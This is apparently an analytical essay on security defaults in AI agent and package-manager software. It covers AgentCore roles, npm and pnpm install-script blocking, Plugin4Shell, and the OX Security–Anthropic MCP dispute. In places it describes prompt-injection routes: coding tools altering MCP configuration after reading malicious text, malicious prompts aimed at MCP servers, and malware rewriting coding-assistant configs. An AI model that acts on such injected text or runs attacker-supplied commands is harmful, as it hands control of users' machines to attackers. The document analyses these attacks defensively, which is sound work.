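| Registry rule or removal | Everyone who uses the registry | Publishing scripts, or builds that need the removed release | Caches, mirrors and other registries |
| Forced update | Nearly every connected copy | Anything incompatible, all at once | Turning updates off, or installing another way |

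### Documentation

Amazon Web Services (AWS) responded to criticism of a permissive default in the starter kit for AgentCore, its platform for building agents, by editing the documentation. According to Metula (2026), a security consultant summarising research by Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks, the kit automatically created roles (sets of permissions in an AWS account) that weren't limited to the agent's own resources. An agent with such a role could read other agents' memory and download private source code. AWS added a note that the defaults were intended "for development and testing only".

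The note may help a developer who reads it before launching an agent. It doesn't change the roles that the kit has already created, and a developer who ran the kit last month has little reason to read the manual again. Generous permissions in a starter kit can help newcomers, who may give up if their first agent stops with a permission error. But a kit could meet that need with permissions that expire after a week or cover only the resources it has just created.

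The worked example in the previous section suggests that a note might achieve little. If the note raised the deployers' replacement rate from 20% to 25%, the number of deployments with the old default would fall from 401,920 to 376,800, or about 6%.

An MCP server's maintainer can also write documentation for the model in each tool's description. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, using 792 malicious prompts aimed at known flaws in 45 servers. With the original descriptions, 56.61% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-4o. That fell to 6.69% after the researchers added each tool's risks and the requests the model should refuse.

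Descriptions that named the wrong risk worked nearly as well, at 9.89%, so much of the benefit may have come from making the model more cautious in general. When the model also had to reconsider each call, the rate with the correct descriptions fell to 0.04%. These are good results for a change that doesn't require editing the server's code, but the descriptions, like instructions in CLAUDE.md, don't change what the software permits.

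### Warnings and deprecation

A warning has the advantage of appearing while someone is using the software. npm relied on warnings before it changed its rule on install scripts, which are programs a package can run on a developer's machine during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gave a month's notice that version 12 would block these scripts unless a project had approved them. From version 11.16.0, npm warned about the scripts it would later block, and a new command listed them so developers could approve the ones they trusted.

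Only people who had already updated to 11.16.0 could see those warnings, which appeared in the output of a command that often runs unattended on a build server. People can also silence a warning in a way that defeats its purpose, as Ultralytics did when it wrote PyTorch's unsafe value into its own code.

Deprecation is a warning attached to a particular release. The release stays in the registry and still works, but npm shows the maintainer's message to anyone who installs it. A maintainer who has tightened a default could, with almost no effort, deprecate every release that has the old one.

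Evidence from npm suggests that many people would keep using the old releases. According to *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems* (2021), 27% of packages with dependencies used at least one deprecated release directly, and 54% used one through their dependencies. Half of the direct uses involved 40 releases, even though the deprecation messages for all 40 named a replacement. Aqua Security's *Deceptive Deprecation* reports 2.1 billion weekly downloads of deprecated packages, but that figure includes packages that nobody had officially deprecated, such as those with no linked repository.

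The figure is higher among transitive dependencies partly because the person who sees the message often can't act on it, since another package's maintainer chose the release. In November 2026, pnpm, an alternative package manager for npm packages, added a command that lists deprecated packages and what brought each one in. The command reports a failure if it finds any, so deprecation can stop a build, but only for teams that choose to run it.

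### Package managers that block install scripts

The change to install scripts is package management's closest parallel to a change in an agent's permission default. Both settings determine whether someone else's code can act without approval, and any project can override them. Few projects overrode npm's default while it was permissive. Robert, who compared the major package registries, had almost never seen anyone turn install scripts off in production.

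pnpm blocked dependencies' install scripts by default in version 10, released in January 2025. npm did the same in version 12 on 8 July 2026, eighteen months later. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or other web addresses unless the user allows them. A project's own scripts still run.

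A rule that affects install scripts can disrupt most projects, even though few packages use them. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), but the average package relies on 79 others. If the scripts were distributed randomly, about 83% of projects with 79 dependencies would have at least one (1 − 0.978⁷⁹). The true share could be higher or lower because the distribution isn't random. Some very popular packages use install scripts, including esbuild, which has about 200 million weekly downloads.

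npm softened the effect by skipping a blocked script with a warning instead of stopping the installation. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, points out that some packages then fail later. If a package needs to compile part of itself during installation, the installation appears to succeed and the program crashes when it tries to load the missing part. Teams can choose to make npm stop with an error instead. pnpm moved further in that direction. Version 10 had already led to a debate about compatibility, as Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*, reported, and a test release of version 11 made an unapproved script an error by default.

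When an SDK blocks a tool call, it can either skip the action silently or return a refusal that names the missing approval. If it skips the action silently, fewer programs will crash at first, but a user may discover much later that a file was never saved. The refusal seems better for agents, since the model can report it to the user.

The new npm default applies only to people who have npm 12, and many developers get npm with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node.js 26.7.0 came with npm 11.19.0, which warns about install scripts but still runs them. The npm team hoped to get version 12 into Node 24 and 26, but Gooding notes that the decision belonged to the Node release team.

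Projects that name an exact package manager version can also miss newer defaults. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, collected configuration files from public projects that had turned on one of pnpm's optional security policies. In October 2026, 34.4% of the 3,441 files that named an exact version named pnpm 10 or earlier, although version 11 had been out for five months. Version 11 introduced a one-day wait before installing new releases, so those projects didn't get it by default, even though they had shown an interest in security by turning on the policy.

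### How people get round a stricter default

npm and pnpm both offer a quick way back to the old behaviour. npm's command for managing install scripts can approve every package at once, according to its manual page, and pnpm has a setting called `dangerouslyAllowAllBuilds`. The setting's name makes the risk plain, but a developer with a broken build and a deadline may use it anyway. Soon after introducing its own rule, pnpm loosened it in version 10.2 to let packages run install scripts when a developer fetches and runs them in a single command.

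OpenSourceMalware's *The Pros and Cons of NPM v12's Security Improvements* predicts that developers will approve scripts by reflex after a few broken builds. It cites VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which used to run certain tasks automatically when someone opened a project. Microsoft turned this off by default in January 2026, but attackers kept using such tasks because many developers had turned the feature back on, or another tool had done it for them. OpenSourceMalware doesn't say how many developers this affected, so the example doesn't show how often people restore old defaults.

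Some users make narrow exceptions when they have the option. Santos-Grueiro studied a policy that makes pnpm refuse a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Weaker evidence may mean that someone published the release with a stolen credential, but it also occurs when a maintainer publishes a fix by hand. Of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install under the policy. One legitimate security fix, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the failures.

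Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories with the policy turned on, 994 of which had an exemption for semver 6.3.1. Those projects allowed one harmless release and kept the protection for everything else. But they had chosen the policy themselves, and people who get a strict default they didn't choose may be less patient.

Maintainers also have to design exceptions that an attacker can't use. One pnpm user asked for the policy to compare releases only within the same major version, which would have let the semver fix through. A maintainer replied that someone with a stolen credential can publish under any major version. pnpm instead let users exempt releases older than an age they choose, which lets old fixes through without exempting a newly published attack. The maintainer's caution was justified, because the user's proposal would have let through one of the malicious releases when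 Santos-Grueiro replayed the March 2026 attack on axios.

In version 10.26, pnpm (2025) added a way to approve install scripts for one exact version of a package, so that a later malicious release would need new approval. Agent software could likewise tie each saved approval to a particular version of a tool or a particular command. The details are easy to get wrong. For example, until November 2026, approving a package by name in pnpm could grant it every permission if the package had no pending request.

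Blocking one method of attack may also lead attackers to use another. A security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs says that Miasma, malware that spreads through npm packages, now changes the configuration files of coding assistants so that it runs whenever a developer opens the project. This makes the defaults of coding agents more important, though npm's change is still useful.

### Limits that lower layers cannot loosen

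A setting can override a default but not an enforced limit, so a new limit can also affect people whose stored settings would preserve the old behaviour. For example, Claude Code does not accept its riskiest starting modes from a repository's files.

npm's restriction on Git dependencies shows why such limits are useful. A developer could tell npm to ignore all install scripts, and a package fetched from Git could still bring a configuration file that caused code to run. The developer had made the strict choice, and a dependency several layers down could undo it. npm 12 closes this gap by refusing the package unless the user has allowed Git dependencies.

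The maintainer of an open-source SDK has less power than a vendor, because anyone can edit the SDK's code. If the SDK requires an approval function before running tools, a developer can supply one that approves everything, or fork the SDK and remove the check. The requirement still helps because many developers won't bother to do either, and a reviewer can notice a function that approves everything more easily than a missing one. Organisations can enforce more on their own machines, since an administrator can prevent employees from changing both the software and its settings.

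The limit burdens people who have a good reason to do what it prevents. A team that runs agents in disposable containers may not need approval prompts, and if the SDK offers no exception, the team will either fork it or stay on the last release without the limit. A fork is the worst outcome for the maintainer, because later fixes may never reach it.

### Registry rules and removal

A registry's operator can enforce a new rule on its own servers, so the rule applies to every user on the same day. In July 2026, PyPI, the Python registry, began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, to prevent attackers from adding malicious files to old releases. The rule also stops maintainers from adding builds for new versions of Python to old releases. Robert reports PyPI's estimate that this would affect 56 of the 15,000 most-downloaded projects.

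npm has made harsher changes. It deleted all of its older type of access token, a stored credential for publishing packages, in December 2025. GitHub then announced limits on tokens that skip two-factor authentication. They would lose the power to change accounts and package access in August 2026, and the power to publish directly around January 2027. A maintainer can't avoid these rules by installing an old version of npm, because the check happens on the server.

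npm encourages maintainers to replace stored tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a named repository's automated build. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8 inside the world's biggest*, reports that researchers found a flaw in this system in October. npm checked the repository's name but not its permanent identifier, so someone could claim an abandoned name and publish under it. The researchers found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub responded with a server-side change, and unverified links between packages and repositories now expire after 48 hours.

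Most of these rules concern who may publish, and a registry would struggle to judge the permission defaults inside a package's code. Skills are easier to check because `allowed-tools` is a labelled field in a file with a known format. A marketplace could reject any skill that approves shell commands in advance, or show users the approval before they install the skill. Neither measure would cover the many skills that people copy directly from one repository to another.

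The operator can also remove a release. The disappearance of an 11-line package from npm caused significant downtime at Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn (Cogo, 2020). Removal makes sense for malicious code, but it is a poor way to retire an old default. It stops new installations, including those of projects that had replaced the default with something safer, while existing deployments keep running with the old value.

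### Plugin4Shell and forced updates

Sometimes a registry can't solve the problem because the faulty code is on the user's machine. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Marketplaces for these agents can list the exact reviewed commit of a plugin. The agents requested that commit but didn't check that they had received it, so the owner of a plugin's repository could get different code installed without any change to the listing.

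A marketplace could reduce the risk in some agents by accepting plugins only from certain hosting sites, but this would exclude sites the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI. The full fix had to go into the agents, because only the agent can check what it has just downloaded, and users had to update them. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it has a commercial interest in the weakness of other marketplaces. It also refers to millions of affected agents without saying how it counted them, though the reason a marketplace couldn't fix the flaw doesn't depend on that number.

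For a flaw like this, the vendor may want to update every copy without waiting for users to act. An agent that updates itself can receive the fix within days, and if the agent needs the vendor's servers, the vendor can refuse connections from old versions. Some copies will still miss the fix because people turn automatic updates off or because some installation methods leave them off by default. The vendor also can't control a fork that doesn't use its servers.

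Fixing Plugin4Shell required only new code, but an old permission default can remain in a saved setting even after a forced update. In the worked example, updating every deployment still left 301,440 with the old default. To replace it, the update would also have to change users' saved settings. This is reasonable if an installer wrote the old value without asking, but harder to justify if the user chose it.

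A vendor that can't tell the difference could ask each user once, with the safer value already selected, or suspend only the most dangerous saved permissions, as Claude Code does in auto mode. Either seems better than silently rewriting everyone's files, which would break some working agents and give people a reason to turn off updates, including the next security fix.

### The dispute over MCP's local servers

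In spring 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about which layer should fix a risky design. A host application starts a local MCP server by running a command, usually from a configuration file. The official MCP SDKs run whatever command they receive without checking whether it is safe.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes products that let outsiders influence that configuration. Some accepted it through a web page, and some coding tools could change it after reading malicious text. OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms. It also submitted a test plugin to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. OX says it repeatedly recommended fixing the SDKs and that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected".

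OX's best argument is about reach. Thousands of developers build on a few SDKs, and each would have to notice the risk and check the input correctly. A change in the SDKs would protect their products as soon as they updated. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed:

- replacing free-form commands with entries from a fixed manifest
- blocking high-risk programs by default
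- requiring developers to turn on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before a command can include changing values
- requiring marketplaces to check that a verified developer has signed each server's security manifest

Anthropic argues that the feature is meant to start a program the user has chosen. The newsletter Ninzaverse quotes the company as saying "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic left developers to check any input from outsiders before it reaches the SDK. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, also said this was the application author's job.

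*200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* summarises a stronger technical argument, that filtering the commands would either break legitimate servers or move the malicious code one step further along. A developer of agent software made the same point in the comments on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. If an attacker has written the server, the command that starts it can look ordinary, and the harm comes from the server itself. The developer concluded that plugin marketplaces and the products that use them should deal with malicious servers.

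OX's own findings give some support to both sides. Upsonic, one of the products OX tested, already had a list of permitted commands, and OX bypassed it using the options of a permitted program. That counts against adding a simple list to the SDKs. But the results also show how slowly a problem disappears when every product has to fix it separately. Of the ten products in OX's table, three had a patch, one had added a warning, and six were marked only as "reported".

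The two sides are partly talking about different attacks. When a user installs a malicious server, the SDK can do little, because the user asked to run that server. When a web form lets a stranger supply the command, the user hasn't asked to run anything, and the SDK's developers could make that mistake harder to make. The dangerous mode looks like the best of the four proposals for this purpose. It would break some products, much as PyTorch's safer loading did, but each developer who needed commands that can change would have to make a visible choice. Anthropic is right that the SDK can't make an untrusted program safe, but whether the SDK should accept an untrusted command so easily is a separate question.

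Protection also depended on what the host application did to get the user's approval before starting a server. The coding tools Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI used the same protocol, and OX considers them all vulnerable, but Windsurf was the only one in which an attack needed no action from the user.

### How many deployments the dispute concerns

OX's figures for the scale of the problem are much weaker evidence than its demonstrations. The company doesn't explain how it arrived at the 150 million downloads, 7,000 public servers and 200,000 vulnerable instances quoted earlier.

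At the rate MCP's maintainers reported in December 2025, the SDKs would reach 150 million downloads in about a month and a half. Many of those downloads would be repeats. Others would be by developers building MCP servers, which don't normally need to start other servers, so the risky function may never run.

The figure of 7,000 public servers is plausible, since it lies between the 640 that Padilla confirmed and the roughly 21,000 that Censys listed. It is less useful as a count of vulnerable servers, because OX's complaint concerns how a host starts a local server. The fact that a server is reachable from the internet doesn't show that a stranger can change the command that starts it.

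The 200,000 figure is about 29 times the number of public servers, and other descriptions have made it sound more certain. It was first given as "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* changed this to more than 200,000 exposed servers, and gave the number of downloads as both 150 million and 50 million on the same page. A later article referred to 200,000 developers.

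Even the count of confirmed flaws varies. OX lists ten products but only nine identifiers, because two products share one, while Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports more than 14. The safest lower limit is the six live platforms on which OX ran commands. An upper limit would require a count of the running copies of products that let outsiders influence the command, and OX hasn't published that count.

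Since then, the changes have mostly come from the developers of individual products. LiteLLM and Bisheng had patches when Tom's Hardware reported the dispute, and OX's table now also lists one for DocsGPT. OX still describes the underlying design as uncorrected. Anthropic had given MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025 but, according to Tom's Hardware, remained responsible for the SDKs. Users of the other products therefore depend on each developer to add a check, or on whoever runs the product to keep it away from untrusted input.

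### How MCP maintainers respond to reported flaws

Shi and colleagues measured how long such corrections take in MCP servers. They collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers from a public database and reports on GitHub, then recorded what each maintainer did.

| Response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Corrected as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Corrected as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
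| Replied but did not correct it | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not respond | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers fixed 41 of the 53 vulnerabilities, taking 37.3 days on average. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data. Neither average is the typical time to a fix, because the first leaves out the unfixed vulnerabilities and the second would have kept growing if the study had gone on longer.

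The corrections changed an average of 203.6 lines in 3.3 files, and four of the 41 didn't fully fix the vulnerability. Changing a permission default could be much quicker, since it may need only one new value, but the maintainer still has to decide which existing programs to break. A security report describes a clear fault and often has a public identifier, while a complaint about a permissive default may be answered with "working as intended", as OX's was.

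These servers were also easier to help than many others. Some of the reports came from 100 popular projects, and each vulnerability had attracted at least one person's attention. Maintainers of obscure servers may be slower or may have left. The 37 days also end when the fix appears in the code, and users who run their own copy then have to install it, which adds to the delay.

### Who is responsible

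The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) treats agent security as a shared responsibility. It says model developers should anticipate how people will use their models and keep working on defences against malicious instructions. Deployers, the organisations that offer agents to users, can isolate agents, restrict their access and monitor what they do. Users decide which agents to run and how much access to grant.

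The brief is much less specific about the companies that supply tools and harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. It describes what they provide but gives them no particular duty, although they write many of the defaults that deployers and users inherit. It does say that security guidance should match the layers each party controls. By that principle, an SDK's maintainers would be responsible for the defaults they set, and a deployer for keeping those defaults in a product. The brief is voluntary, so nobody has to accept this division.

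The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) is a binding law on software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the finished product. Manufacturers must supply products with a "secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Where applicable, they must also turn on automatic security updates by default and give users an easy way to opt out.

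The Act entered into force in December 2024 and, as adopted, applies in stages. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The secure-by-default requirement and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty still covers them. This exemption is similar to GitHub's for existing repositories, and some old defaults may remain lawful for years.

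The Act doesn't cover people who develop free and open-source software without commercial activity. It creates a category of "open-source software steward" for organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain problems, but they don't have to meet the secure-by-default requirement and can't receive administrative fines under the Act.

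Suppose a foundation maintains a free SDK that runs tools without asking, and a company uses it to build an agent that it sells in the EU. The foundation could qualify as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, in which case it would have no duty under the Act to change the default. The company is the manufacturer, so it must check the components it uses and supply a secure configuration, even if that means overriding the SDK's default. The Act doesn't specify whether a secure configuration for an agent includes asking a person before it deletes a file. Regulators and technical standards will have to settle that. Until they do, two companies could interpret the same requirement differently and ship opposite defaults.
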